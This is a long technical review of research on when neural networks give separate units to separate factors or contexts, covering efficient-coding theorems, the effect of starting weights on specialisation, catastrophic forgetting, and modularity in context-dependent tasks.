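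Mixed units need extra bias, as in the rotated code for a and b, and this raises their average squared activity. A unit's average squared activity equals its variance plus the square of its mean, which here is its bias. Consider a mixed unit that carries 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂. Independent factors sometimes take their extreme values together, so this sum can fall to −1.4a, and the unit needs a bias of 1.4a to stay non-negative. Two separate units carrying 0.8e₁ and 0.6e₂ need biases of 0.8a and 0.6a. The total variance is the same either way, but the mixed unit's squared bias is 1.96a², while the separate units' squared biases add up to 1.00a².

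In the second theorem, the network receives only mixtures of the factors and must reconstruct them with a linear readout. If the mixing directions are orthogonal and equally strong, and the readout weights have a fixed total size, then each unit in the most efficient linear code again represents at most one factor.

Simulations by Whittington and colleagues agreed with the theory. They trained networks with one hidden layer on mixtures of six independent factors, penalising negative activity, activity energy and large weights. The networks developed a distinct group of units for each factor, but dropping any one of the three penalties led to mixed units. A penalty that encourages sparse activity did not have the same effect. In ReLU networks with five hidden layers, every layer separated the factors if the inputs were linear mixtures. When the researchers cubed the inputs, the early layers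 stayed mixed and only the later layers separated the factors.

Another theorem, closer to the case of contexts, concerns equally likely, mutually exclusive categories that a linear readout must identify. The most efficient code uses each unit for at most one category. Responses to two categories are easiest to tell apart when they are orthogonal, and two non-negative patterns can be orthogonal only if no unit is active in both. Whittington and colleagues suggest that this could explain why different neurons take part in different tasks in trained animals. However, the theorem doesn't cover networks in which the correct response to some other input depends on the context, because it assumes that the network reports the category itself.

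### A square and a diamond

Independence turns out to be a stronger condition than separation needs. Dorrell and colleagues analysed a linear autoencoder, a network that encodes its input in a hidden layer and then reproduces the input from that layer. If s is the list of factors, the network must satisfy

z = W_in s + b_in,  s = W_out z + b_out,  z ≥ 0

and the best code minimises

⟨‖z‖²⟩ + λ(‖W_in‖² + ‖W_out‖²)

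The first term is the average energy of the activity. The second is the sum of all squared weights, multiplied by a constant λ that sets how strongly weights are penalized relative to activity.

Two small datasets show what determines whether giving each factor its own unit is more efficient than mixing factors. Each dataset has two factors, s₁ and s₂, and four equally likely points. The points form a square, (±1, ±1), in the first dataset and a diamond, (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), in the second. One code gives each factor its own unit. The other rotates that code by 45 degrees, so its units carry (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₂ − s₁)/√2. In both codes, each unit has the smallest bias that keeps its activity non-negative.

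The square is the earlier example with a and b at twice the scale, so the energies of 1 and 1.5 become 4 for separate units and 6 for the rotated code. The diamond reverses the order:

| Dataset | Code | Total variance | Sum of squared biases | Mean energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | separate units | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Square | rotated 45° | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Diamond | separate units | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Diamond | rotated 45° | 1 | 1 | 2 |

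Rotation changes neither the total variance nor the size of the weights, so the whole difference comes from the biases. On the square, both factors can be at their lowest value together, and a mixed unit needs a large bias to handle that case. On the diamond, one factor is always zero when the other is at an extreme, so a mixed unit needs a bias of only 0.71, while a separate unit still needs 1.

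The two factors are uncorrelated in both datasets, so correlation doesn't explain the result. If two opposite corners of the square each make up 47.5% of the data and the other two 2.5% each, the factors have a correlation of 0.9, but the energies are still 4 and 6 because the rare corners still occur and determine the biases.

The diamond also resembles two contexts, each with its own relevant variable, in which the irrelevant variable stays at zero. So when two variables are active at different times, minimizing energy favors a linear code that mixes them in the same units. But a linear code can't solve a contextual task, so the resemblance shows only what minimizing energy favors, not how a network would solve the task.

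### The condition for any dataset

Theorem 2.1 of Dorrell and colleagues generalises the comparison to any finite dataset. Let s̄ be the factors after subtracting their averages, with signs chosen so that no factor's minimum is further from zero than its maximum. The optimal code gives each unit at most one factor if and only if

(minᵢ w·s̄ᵢ)² + Σⱼ≠ₖ wⱼwₖ⟨s̄ⱼs̄ₖ⟩ > Σⱼ (wⱼ minᵢ s̄ᵢⱼ)²

for every set of weights w that combines at least two factors. Here i runs over the data points, and j and k over the factors. The first term on the left is the squared bias that a mixed unit with weights w would need. The second adjusts for correlations, which raise or lower the mixed unit's variance. The right side is the sum of the squared biases that separate units would need to carry the same signals. If even one set of weights breaks the inequality, the optimal code contains some mixed units.

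With w = (1, 1), the left side is 4 for the square and 1 for the diamond, and the right side is 2 for both.

The constant λ doesn't appear in the condition because separate units always minimise the weight penalty. For a given strength of encoding, that penalty is smallest when the factors have orthogonal directions in the hidden layer, as they do when each factor has its own unit. Mixing can therefore lower the total penalty only by reducing the activity penalty.

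An equivalent version of the theorem is easier to picture. Let F be the matrix with each factor's squared minimum on the diagonal and the negative of each pair's covariance elsewhere. The points y that satisfy yᵀF⁻¹y = 1 usually form an ellipse. The optimal code separates the factors if and only if the convex hull of the data (in two dimensions, the shape of a rubber band stretched around the data points) encloses this ellipse. The square and the diamond have the same F, and the ellipse for both is a circle of radius 1. The square encloses this circle, while the diamond lies inside it.

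The optimal code therefore separates the factors whenever the data include every corner of their joint range. This part of the result also holds for factors with several dimensions, such as a position on a circle, and for other activity penalties that grow faster than the activity itself. If the penalty is proportional to activity, mixed codes can be as efficient as separate ones.

Dorrell and colleagues checked the theorem by numerical optimisation. In one dataset, removing a single critical point changed the optimal code from separate to mixed. Across many generated datasets, the inequalities predicted which codes would separate, but a measure of statistical dependence between the factors did not.

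The theorem assumes that the network receives the factors themselves or an orthogonal mixture of them. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) extends it to inputs that mix the factors along non-orthogonal directions. The weight penalty then favors codes whose overlap matches the overlap between the factors in the input. This can make the optimal code mix factors it would otherwise separate, or separate factors it would otherwise mix. The shape of the ellipse now depends on the mixing and on λ, so the strength of the weight penalty matters in this case.

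The 2026 paper also bears on the dispute between geometry and tuning, because it gives a condition under which single units are not arbitrary. Rotating a code preserves its geometry but may push some activity below zero, which is not allowed. If the units' responses differ enough from one another, as defined by another ellipse condition, every rotation produces negative activity unless it only reorders the units, so all optimal codes contain the same units. In an example with two units that each respond to a range of positions, the units were fixed in this way when the ranges were well apart. When the ranges overlapped, a rotation produced two differently tuned units with the same geometry.

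### Tests in nonlinear networks

The proofs cover linear codes, so Dorrell and colleagues tested the qualitative prediction in networks outside the theorem's scope. They altered the training data in three main ways: cutting a corner from the factors' joint range, removing data from elsewhere in the range, or adding correlations while keeping all the corners. Removing a corner should produce the most mixing, even when the other changes make the factors equally dependent.

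They measured separation with a score called conditional InfoM. For each unit and factor, it estimates how much information the unit's activity provides about the factor when the other factors are known. Without that condition, a unit that encodes one factor would seem to encode any factor correlated with it. The score divides each unit's largest value by the sum of its values, averages over units, and rescales the result so that 1 means each unit is informative about only one factor and 0 means each unit is equally informative about every factor. With two factors, a unit with values of 0.6 and 0.2 scores 0.75 before rescaling and 0.5 after.

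The first test was what-where regression. The input was a 9 × 9 image with one lit pixel, and a network with 25 hidden units had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in ("where") and its position within that region ("what"). When the two factors were independent, networks with ReLU units, which keep activity non-negative, and penalties on weights and activity formed separate groups of units for what and where. Networks with neither non-negative activity nor these penalties also solved the task, but each unit responded to particular values of both factors.

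Cutting a corner from the data produced mixed units, and larger cuts produced more of them. Removing a single corner point was not enough to cause mixing. This fits the theory, because a nine-by-nine grid without one corner point still encloses its ellipse. Removing points along the diagonals had little effect, even when the gaps reached all four corners. Duplicating points along a diagonal, which correlates "what" with "where" but keeps every combination, caused less mixing than a cut that created the same statistical dependence.

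Two further tests gave the same ordering. One used a nonlinear autoencoder with three factors and six units in its narrowest layer. The other used a quantised-latent autoencoder and 12,288 computer-generated images that varied in six factors. Each of this autoencoder's 12 code units can take only ten values, and training penalises the network's weights heavily. The network allows negative activity. Dorrell and colleagues regard the quantised units as a counterpart to their constraints, because they also make the individual axes special and limit how much of the space the code can use. The image test therefore supports the importance of corners, but it doesn't test the bias argument.

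Recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves at each time step, provide a different check because time determines which combinations of values occur. Dorrell and colleagues required linear recurrent networks to produce two waves of different frequencies. If one frequency is twice the other, the pair (cos t, cos 2t) always lies on the parabola y = 2x² − 1. The second wave is at its lowest only when the first is at zero, so two corners of the square stay empty. They proved that the optimal code mixes the waves when one frequency is a whole-number multiple of the other and separates them when the ratio is irrational. For other ratios, such as 3 to 2, they have a proof only for special cases, but the waves separated in simulations. ReLU recurrent networks behaved the same way on a harder version of the task.

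In the last of these tests, a student network with 64 ReLU units learned to reproduce the output of a small random recurrent network, the teacher. The researchers chose the teacher's inputs to control which combinations of hidden activity occurred. The student's units stayed separate when the teacher's two hidden variables were correlated but still reached all the corners. Making the corners rarer reduced separation gradually, and removing them reduced it faster.

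### Space and reward in the entorhinal cortex

Dorrell and colleagues also applied the theory to two sets of brain recordings that seemed to conflict. The entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, contains grid cells, which fire when an animal is at any of the positions that form a hexagonal lattice. In experiments published in 2019, Lisa Giocomo's group found that rewards rotated the lattice but the cells still coded only for space. Jozsef Csicsvari's group found that grid cells shifted their firing towards rewarded places, so the cells coded for both space and reward.

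Whittington and colleagues had explained the difference by whether reward and position were independent. They trained model networks to predict location, objects and the best action in a simulated world of 256 positions. When the objects' positions changed between worlds, some units behaved like grid cells and others responded to positions relative to an object. When the objects stayed in the same places, the grid-like units warped around them. But Dorrell and colleagues point out that reward and position were not independent in either experiment. Giocomo's animals also found rewards much more often in some places than in others.

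The two experiments do differ in the range of position and reward combinations they allowed. Giocomo's group alternated between rewarding particular places and letting the animals forage for randomly scattered rewards, so every combination remained possible. Csicsvari's group kept the reward sites fixed for a day, which ruled out most combinations. Dorrell and colleagues modelled this difference with linear recurrent networks that tracked position in a 3 × 3 room and displacement from a reward. In some rooms the reward could be anywhere, and in the others it was in one of two fixed places. The networks kept separate units for position and reward unless every room had fixed rewards, in which case mixed units appeared.

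This explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the results were known, and the two experiments it rests on differed in other ways. Their results may also differ less than the theory requires. Nautilus' *Goals and Rewards Redraw the Brain's Map of the World* describes both research groups as finding that training with rewards deformed the grid maps. A stronger test would use the same animals and vary only the set of possible reward positions.

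In a second simulation, a network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated but could occur in every combination, and each unit encoded just one object. When Dorrell and colleagues analysed the units as if there were only two objects, units that encoded the third seemed to respond to both of the others. Some of the mixed selectivity reported in neural recordings could therefore come from a variable that the experimenter left out, although the researchers accept that many entorhinal neurons really are mixed.

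### Optimal codes and trained networks

Whittington and colleagues left the linear assumption out of the published version of their second theorem, an error that Jacob Zavatone-Veth found. The corrected version includes a counterexample that shows why the assumption is needed. It has two independent factors, each uniform between −1 and 1, and four ReLU units that carry the positive and negative parts of two rotated mixtures of the factors. Since each half of a signal has its own unit, no unit needs a bias. All four units are mixed, but the code's energy is 2/3, compared with 4/3 for the best linear code with readout weights of the same size.

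This doesn't make mixing more energy-efficient in general. Four ReLU units that carry the positive and negative parts of the original factors also have an energy of 2/3. In this example, rectification removes the bias that raised the energy of the mixed code, and the two codes no longer differ in energy. For ReLU networks, the case for separation therefore depends on the simulations.

Even when a variable can be split between two units, a single unit type is sometimes more efficient. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell et al.) derives the condition for a non-negative variable I, which is that the probability that I is zero exceeds ⟨I⟩²/⟨I²⟩. For a variable that is otherwise uniform between 0 and 1, a single unit type is more efficient if the variable is zero more than about 43% of the time.

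Exact reconstruction is another strong assumption, because it lets a combination that occurs once in a million examples determine the whole code. Dorrell and colleagues considered a square in which one corner had a probability of 1%. With a heavy penalty on errors, the optimal code separated the factors. With a lighter penalty, it mixed them and got the rare corner wrong. In practice, then, the corners have to be common enough to be worth encoding if the optimal code is to separate the factors.

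Ordinary networks meet the theory's conditions only loosely. ReLU units are non-negative, and weight decay, a standard training method, penalizes squared weights as the theory does. But in the linear autoencoder, only the activity penalty distinguishes separate units from a rotated code, and ordinary training usually omits it. The theorem also requires more units than factors, so it does not apply to layers in superposition.

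Weight decay on its own can even encourage sharing. *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (2023) shows that, in networks with ReLU or similar units, weight decay favours solutions in which every output depends on the same few units. For example, if two outputs both need ReLU(x), the smallest possible sum of squared weights is 4 with a separate unit for each, but 2√2, or about 2.83, with one shared unit, because both outputs use the same incoming weight. *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions* (2024) shows that training one network on several tasks can produce very different functions from training a separate network on each, even when the tasks are unrelated.

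These findings are compatible with the autoencoder results, in which each output needs a different factor. When two contexts need the same feature, however, weight decay favours reusing units. Penalties on activity and on weights can therefore have opposite effects, so knowing only that a network is regularised is not enough to predict whether it will reuse units.

Finally, training may not reach the optimum that the theory identifies. Dorrell and colleagues show that many of these coding problems are convex, meaning that every local optimum is global, if the solution is described by the similarity between the responses to each pair of inputs. The result requires more units than data points, and it doesn't carry over to gradient descent, which adjusts weights, because the problem is not convex in the weights and activities. The simulated networks did reach separate codes when the theory predicted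 they would, but they were small and were trained with the penalties that the theory assumes.

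## How starting weights decide between specialised and shared units

Theories of efficient codes compare trained networks, so they leave out the starting weights. Two networks with the same architecture can learn the same task equally well but divide it among their units differently because they started from different random weights. One network may specialise, with a single unit representing a feature and the others staying inactive for it, while several units may share that feature in the other network.

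### Teachers and students

Much of the evidence comes from the teacher-student set-up. The teacher is a small network with fixed random weights. It labels random inputs, and a second network, the student, trains on those labels. Because researchers know the teacher's weights, they can measure the overlap between each student unit's incoming weights and those of each hidden unit in the teacher. In a specialised student, most of these overlaps are near zero and a few are large.

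Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, gave students more hidden units than their teachers and compared ReLU units with sigmoidal units, whose output levels off at both ends. In one experiment, the teacher had two hidden units, the student had five, and only the first layer of weights could change. Sigmoidal students typically went through a long plateau in which every unit resembled every teacher unit about equally. Then individual student units came to match individual teacher units, and the error fell sharply. In ReLU students, every unit kept some overlap with the teacher's units. They attributed this to the fact that a sum of ReLU units is easy to rewrite as a sum of a different number of them.

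The two kinds of student differed in their starting weights as well as their activation function, so the activation function alone may not explain the difference in specialisation. The starting weights had a variance of 1 in the sigmoidal networks and 1/√N in the ReLU networks, where N is the number of inputs. This experiment had 784 inputs, which makes 1/√N about 0.036.

Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, reversed both outcomes by choosing starting weights that made a ReLU student specialise and kept a sigmoidal student from specialising. They then varied the starting weights systematically, using a teacher with one hidden unit and a student with two. The student's readout weights began at (r cos θ, r sin θ), so r set their size and θ set their asymmetry. At θ = 0 only one hidden unit had a nonzero readout weight, and at θ = 45°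 the two weights were equal. After training, an entropy score measured how evenly the two units contributed, from 0 when only one contributed to about 0.69 when they contributed equally. For both ReLU and sigmoidal students, asymmetric readout weights were the strongest influence towards specialisation, though the overall size of the weights in each layer also mattered.

### Two units and one feature

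To explain the effect of starting weights, Jarvis and colleagues used a linear network with two hidden units that learn one association of strength s. Each unit forms its own pathway, and the two pathways compete in a neural race. Let w be the length of a unit's incoming weight vector, h its output weight and ω = hw its contribution. If the incoming weights already point in the right direction, h and w each change in proportion to the other, as in the smallest linear network, so h² and w² always change by the same amount. The imbalance

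λ = h² − w²

keeps its starting value throughout training. When the inputs are whitened, which means uncorrelated and of equal variance, a single pathway obeys

τ dω/dt = √(λ² + 4ω²) (s − ω)

With λ = 0, this is the equation for a balanced pair of weights from the theory of learning speed. In the full solution, time always appears multiplied by k/τ, where

k = √(4s² + λ²)

For s = 1, k is 2 when λ = 0 and about 10.2 when λ = 10. The learning times differ by a larger factor. Starting from ω = 0.001, a pathway with λ = 10 takes about 0.07τ on its own to learn half of the association, compared with 3.45τ for a balanced one. The unbalanced pathway avoids the slow start because its large output weight immediately makes the input weights grow.

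Jarvis and colleagues define a pathway's escaping time as when its contribution first exceeds a small threshold, and its hitting time as when its contribution comes within that threshold of its final value. The network specialises if the faster pathway's hitting time comes before the slower one's escaping time. The slower pathway also falls further behind as the faster one removes their shared error. Jarvis and colleagues could not solve the coupled equations in closed form, so they mapped the outcomes numerically.

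The table gives the final contributions for particular cases in which s = 1 and both pathways start at ω = 0.001.

| Imbalance of unit 1 | Imbalance of unit 2 | Final contribution of unit 1 | Final contribution of unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

One unit takes over only if its imbalance is many times larger than the other's. If both units have a large imbalance, they don't specialise. Even when the imbalances differ twofold, the slower unit does a third of the work.

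This equation gives the same speed for λ and −λ only because it assumes that the incoming weights already point the right way. Wang (2026), in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, removed that assumption. Multiplying a ReLU unit's output weight by a positive number and dividing its incoming weights by the same number doesn't change what the network computes. Two networks can therefore start with the same function and differ only in how each unit's strength is divided between its input and output weights.

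In Wang's main example, eight student units start with the same direction and each contributes 1/8. If all eight have the same imbalance, they learn the teacher's feature together and share it equally. In a second network, one favoured unit has an imbalance of 32 and the other seven have −32. The favoured unit starts with an output weight of about 5.66 and incoming weights of length 0.022, while each of the others starts with an output weight of 0.022 and incoming weights of length about 5.66. The favoured unit initially turns towards the teacher's direction about 65,000 times as fast as the others, so it removes the error before they have turned much. Their contributions then shrink to zero. Wang proved that the favoured unit takes over in this way whenever the imbalance is large enough and the units start within 60 degrees of the teacher's direction. Both networks end with the same function.

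The teacher had two features, and the student units started in different directions. In all 20 runs, moving the positive imbalances from units 1 and 4 to units 2 and 3 changed which units learned the features. The starting directions still mattered, because if both units with positive imbalances began nearer the first feature, other units could keep part of the second.

According to *Get rich quick* (2024), linear networks learn features rapidly only from balanced starting weights, while nonlinear networks can learn them faster from unbalanced weights if the imbalance makes the earlier layers learn faster. The linear model explains why one unit can come to dominate, but it is a poor guide to how fast a nonlinear network will change its features.

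### From single units to meaningful factors

Jarvis and colleagues also tested whether starting weights affect disentanglement in a network that learns from images. They trained a β-VAE on 3DShapes, a collection of computer-generated images with known factors. A β-VAE is a variational autoencoder, which adds random noise to the few variables in its narrow hidden layer. An adjustable penalty limits how much information these variables carry, which tends to separate the factors.

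The experiment varied the gain, a number that multiplies the usual size of the starting weights. The first block of encoder layers had a gain of g and the readout layer had a gain of 1/g, with g between 0.3 and 3. The readout's gain was 11 times that of the earlier layers at g = 0.3 and one-ninth of it at g = 3. The disentanglement score is high when each code variable helps predict only one factor. This score fell as g rose, while the reconstruction error stayed about the same. In the paper's examples, changing a single code variable altered one property of the image at g = 0.3 and a mixture of properties at g = 2.

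This fits the prediction that relatively large output weights favour specialisation, but the test used only one dataset, one architecture and four runs per setting. Jarvis and colleagues call it preliminary.

A second test, in the appendix to *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, used a sparse autoencoder, a wide network that re-encodes another network's activity with units that are mostly inactive. It expanded 16 code variables, learned from images of handwritten digits, into 2,048 units. Such networks usually need a penalty on activity to become sparse. Without the penalty, larger starting weights in the decoder than in the encoder made each unit respond to fewer images. This imbalance had no visible effect when the penalty was applied, so an explicit training pressure can override the influence of the starting weights.

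Specialisation in the theory means that few units are active for each feature. A feature may be any direction in the input that helps with the task. A student unit can specialise perfectly in a teacher unit with random weights, even though that teacher unit represents nothing a person would recognise. In the β-VAE, the penalty and the choice of images may be a large part of why the code variables are meaningful.

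A unit whose weights match one thing does not necessarily respond only to that thing. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 25 clusters of inputs, each with its own direction that determined the answer. The clusters acted as contexts, although the networks received no cluster labels. Among active ReLU units, 15.7% had weights that closely matched the directions of a single cluster. Only 65.7% of those units drew more than half of their activity, measured as mean squared response, from that cluster, so about one active unit in ten met both criteria. With GELU, a smoother version of ReLU, 77.7% of active units matched one cluster, but fewer than half of those responded mainly to it.

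### Forgetting and Maslow's hammer

Specialisation affects how much a network forgets when it learns tasks one after another. Training on a second task often destroys what the network learned from the first, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Ramasesh and colleagues found that forgetting was worst when the tasks were of intermediate similarity, whereas researchers had traditionally expected it to increase steadily as the tasks became less similar.

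Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2022), in *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting*, proposed an explanation based on single units. Their student had two hidden units and learned from two teachers in turn, each with one hidden unit. It used the same hidden layer for both tasks but a separate readout for each, so in principle it could learn both tasks perfectly. After the first task, one student unit matched the first teacher and the other was almost inactive. What happened next depended on how similar the teachers were:

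- With unrelated teachers, the idle unit learned the second task and the first unit hardly moved.
- With identical teachers, the network reused the first unit, which was still correct for both tasks.
- With partly similar teachers, the first unit already fitted the second task to some extent, so gradient descent turned it towards the second teacher and used the idle unit for the rest. This damaged performance on the first task.

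Greater similarity made the specialised unit move faster after the switch but also made reuse less harmful. Forgetting depends on both effects, so it is greatest at intermediate similarity. The name refers to Abraham Maslow's remark that a person whose only tool is a hammer is tempted to treat everything as a nail.

Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern with pictures of clothing. They blended two image-classification tasks to vary their similarity, then silenced each hidden unit in turn to see how much the error rose. The first task depended mostly on one or two units, and the more similar the second task was, the more it tended to depend on the same units.

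In these experiments, specialising in a feature didn't determine whether the two tasks had separate units. A student whose units specialised in individual features used separate units for unrelated tasks but reused one unit for identical tasks.

The explanation also depends on the student specialising during the first task. Jarvis and colleagues chose starting weights that prevented this. Both units then carried the first feature, so the student had no idle unit and reused its whole representation for the second task. Forgetting now fell steadily as the tasks became more similar. It could also fall steadily after specialisation if the second task's readout started with large, asymmetric weights, because these also led the student to reuse the first unit. The curves had similar shapes when the network learned to classify five handwritten digits and then a second set of five that overlapped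 with the first to varying degrees.

Later papers report different relations between task similarity and forgetting. In *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026), forgetting increased steadily as the tasks shared fewer classes. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) distinguishes whether tasks use the same features from whether they use them in the same way. Without shared features, there was almost no forgetting. With shared features, forgetting was U-shaped, lowest when the tasks used them in moderately similar ways, whereas in Lee and colleagues' experiments it peaked at intermediate similarity. Some of this forgetting occurred even though the features kept their directions, because the second task had strengthened them and the first task's readout no longer matched their scale. The curve's shape alone is therefore weak evidence about whether a network has specialised, because it also depends on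 how the experiment defines similarity.

### Protecting the important weights

Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, is a standard method for reducing forgetting. After the first task it estimates how important each weight is. While the network learns the second task, EWC adds the penalty

(ξ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (Wᵢ − Wᵢ*)²

where Wᵢ* is a weight's value after the first task, Fᵢ is its estimated importance and ξ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty protects important weights and leaves the others free to change.

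This only works if importance differs between units. Suppose the weights of two units have importances of 1 and 0. A strong penalty then holds the first unit's weights in place and leaves the second unit free to learn the new task. If both have an importance of 0.5, the penalty restrains them equally, and no value of ξ can protect the old task while leaving a unit free.

Jarvis and colleagues found that, at intermediate task similarity, a specialised student learned both tasks well with ξ = 0.01 or 0.0001. In a student with shared units, ξ = 1 prevented most forgetting but also new learning, while ξ = 0.000001 allowed severe forgetting.

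Replay mixes examples from the old task into the new training. Lee and colleagues found that when the two tasks had intermediate similarity, restarting from random weights and training on both tasks gave better results than adding replay to the already trained network.

Another solution is to reserve capacity in advance. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) describes a teacher-student model in which a training procedure confined the first task to a fraction of the network's directions, so the network didn't have to specialise by itself to leave the others free. This eliminated forgetting at every level of task similarity.

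### When built-in modules help

Starting weights also affect how much a network benefits from modules that a designer provides. In *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning*, an ICML workshop paper, Korte, Adriano and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent networks on task A, then on task B, and then tested them on task A again. In each task, the network had to learn where six plants belonged on a circular dial in summer and in winter. Within each task, the winter position was the summer position shifted by a fixed angle. Task B used new plants, and its angle was the same as in task A, slightly different or very different.

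One type of network had a single group of 50 recurrent units. The other had two unconnected groups of 25. One group received the inputs for task A, the other received those for task B, and both fed a shared readout. Korte and colleagues multiplied the starting weights by 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 2, and trained about 3,050 networks in total.

With large starting weights, which favour lazy learning, the modular and single networks performed similarly. With small starting weights, activity occupied fewer dimensions, and the single network got worse at task A after learning task B, especially when the two angles were very different. The modular network continued to perform well. Its activity for the two tasks also occupied increasingly different directions as the angles diverged, a pattern that was less clear in the single network.

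The advantage remained even with up to half of the possible connections between modules added. It weakened when both modules received all the inputs, so part of the benefit came from routing each task to its own module.

These experiments show when separate units are useful, but not that a network will develop them on its own, because the designers created the modules and routed the inputs. The scale of the starting weights also changes both the course of training and the dimension of the activity. Korte and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to the learning regimes that this scale produces, and leave open whether it holds for longer and more varied sequences of tasks.

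*The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) also found that richer learning, meaning more feature learning, improved performance on stationary data but not on data that changed over time. A shared layer that hardly changes can't lose much of what it represents, which may be why Korte and colleagues' single network did well with large starting weights.

### How long the starting weights matter

Most of the theory assumes plain gradient descent with very small steps. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested how much the scale of the starting weights still affects a finished network under more practical conditions. They trained image classifiers from starting weights at 25 scales. With plain stochastic gradient descent and a low learning rate, test accuracy ranged from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, although every network fitted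 its training data almost perfectly. Training for 5,000 epochs left this gap essentially unchanged.

With the common optimiser Adam, the gap in the same comparison was only 4.3 percentage points. A well-tuned training setup with a higher learning rate, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the training images removed it. This may be partly because, in Wang's equations, weight decay makes the imbalance shrink exponentially instead of staying constant, so it can determine which unit wins only if it acts early.

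Das and colleagues varied the overall scale of the weights and measured accuracy, but they did not vary the imbalance between layers or measure specialisation. Networks with equal accuracy can still divide features differently, as Wang's two networks did. Jarvis and colleagues trained their β-VAE with Adam, and its disentanglement still depended on the starting gain. Practical training weakens some effects of the starting weights, but these experiments did not test whether it also makes networks converge on the same division of work among units.

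## Experiments with networks trained on context-dependent tasks

The data, as well as the optimiser, penalties and starting weights, affect how a network divides up its units. Johnston and Fusi kept one architecture and varied how the input presents the variables and how many decisions the network must make in each context. Their preprint came out in 2024 and had a new title by January 2026. *When and why modular representations emerge*, the retitled version, keeps the main finding that specialised groups of units form only when the input is low-dimensional, but now states it for complex behaviour in general, with context-dependent behaviour as one example. The 2024 version gives the contextual experiments in detail.

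### Three decision variables and two contexts

Each stimulus has nine binary variables. Three are decision variables, which can affect the answer. Two signal the context, with exactly one on at a time. The other four are irrelevant. For the fruit shopper, ripeness and size would be decision variables, the purpose of the purchase would be the context, and the colour of the price tag would be irrelevant.

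A task is a yes-or-no question with a separate rule for each context:

t(x) = sign(T₁ · x) in context 1, and sign(T₂ · x) in context 2

Here x is the list of variables, and T₁ and T₂ are random sets of weights on the decision variables. A linear readout of the variables could apply either rule alone, but usually not both. The network answers between 1 and 20 such questions about every stimulus, each through its own output unit. It has 600 inputs and one hidden layer of 200 ReLU units.

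The inputs range from disentangled, where each variable has its own direction, to fully mixed, where each combination of values has its own direction. Seven free binary variables and two contexts make 256 combinations. In the fully mixed input, two stimuli that differ only in an irrelevant variable are as far apart as any other two. Intermediate inputs are weighted blends of the two extremes, and Johnston and Fusi hold the overall strength of the input constant. A linear readout can already perform every task from the fully mixed input, so the hidden layer does not need to rearrange it.

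### Measuring separation by context

Johnston and Fusi measure unit-level modularity by averaging each hidden unit's activity within each context. They count the units whose average is below 0.01 in every context but one, then divide by the total number of hidden units.

Their second measure, subspace specialisation, can detect separation even when the same units are active in both contexts. They use principal component analysis to find the directions that the layer's activity spans in each context, then calculate the overlap between the two sets:

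a = Tr(U₁ᵀ U₂ U₂ᵀ U₁) / min(P₁, P₂)

The columns of U₁ and U₂ are the directions for the two contexts, and P₁ and P₂ are the numbers of directions. The overlap is 1 when the two subspaces coincide and 0 when they are orthogonal.

A small overlap between contexts is not enough to show modularity, because a fully mixed code also separates ripe fruit from unripe, large from small, and so on. Johnston and Fusi therefore repeat the calculation for every other variable, comparing the stimuli for which it is on with those for which it is off. Subspace specialisation is the logarithm of the ratio of the average overlap for those variables to the overlap for the contexts, with negative values set to zero. If the overlaps are 0.8 and 0.4, the score is ln 2, or about 0.69. A layer with context-specific units also scores above zero, so the measure adds information only when few units are context-specific.

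### Three outcomes

The networks developed three kinds of hidden layer:

| Input | Few tasks | Many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Disentangled | context-specific units | context-specific units |
| Fully mixed | no modular structure | shared units, separate subspaces |

When Johnston and Fusi trained networks on disentangled inputs, a clustering algorithm found groups of units that were active in one context and nearly silent in the other, regardless of the number of tasks. These context-specific units disappeared when the inputs were mixed beyond a critical level. Contexts then occupied separate subspaces only if the network performed enough tasks.

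The map of the three regimes uses low thresholds for modularity. A network counts as modular at the level of units if more than 5% of its units are context-specific, or just over ten out of 200. It counts as modular by subspace if its specialisation score exceeds 0.05, which only requires the contexts to overlap about 5% less than the other variables do. Networks with disentangled inputs easily passed the first threshold, but even in these networks the plotted fraction of context-specific units stays below one half.

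### Why extra tasks favour a split by context

A network can solve a contextual task by dividing the stimuli into two sets and using different units for each, if a linear readout can handle each set. Splitting by context always works. With only one task, other splits often work too. In the selection task described earlier, the answer is a in one context and b in the other, and a network could split the stimuli by a. When a is on, the answer is yes unless the second context applies and b is off. When a is off, the answer is no unless the second context applies and b is on. A linear readout can compute both rules, so the network could have one group of units for "a on" and another for "a off", and neither group would be specific to either context.

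With a third decision variable, d, splitting by d doesn't help with the first task because both halves still contain the whole problem. A second task that uses b in one context and d in the other rules out splitting by a. A third task that uses a and d rules out splitting by b, leaving only the split by context.

Johnston and Fusi calculate how quickly the alternatives disappear. They assume for this purpose that each rule depends on a single decision variable. With D decision variables, the chance that a random task leaves a given alternative intact is

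p = 1 − ((D − 1)/D)² + (D − 1)/(2D²)

and the expected number of alternatives after n tasks is D pⁿ. This gives:

| Tasks | D = 2 | D = 3 | D = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 | 2.00 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 1.03 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.001 |

So separation by subspace should increase with the number of tasks, and sooner when there are more decision variables. Both predictions held in networks trained on disentangled inputs, even though the networks' rules combined several variables.

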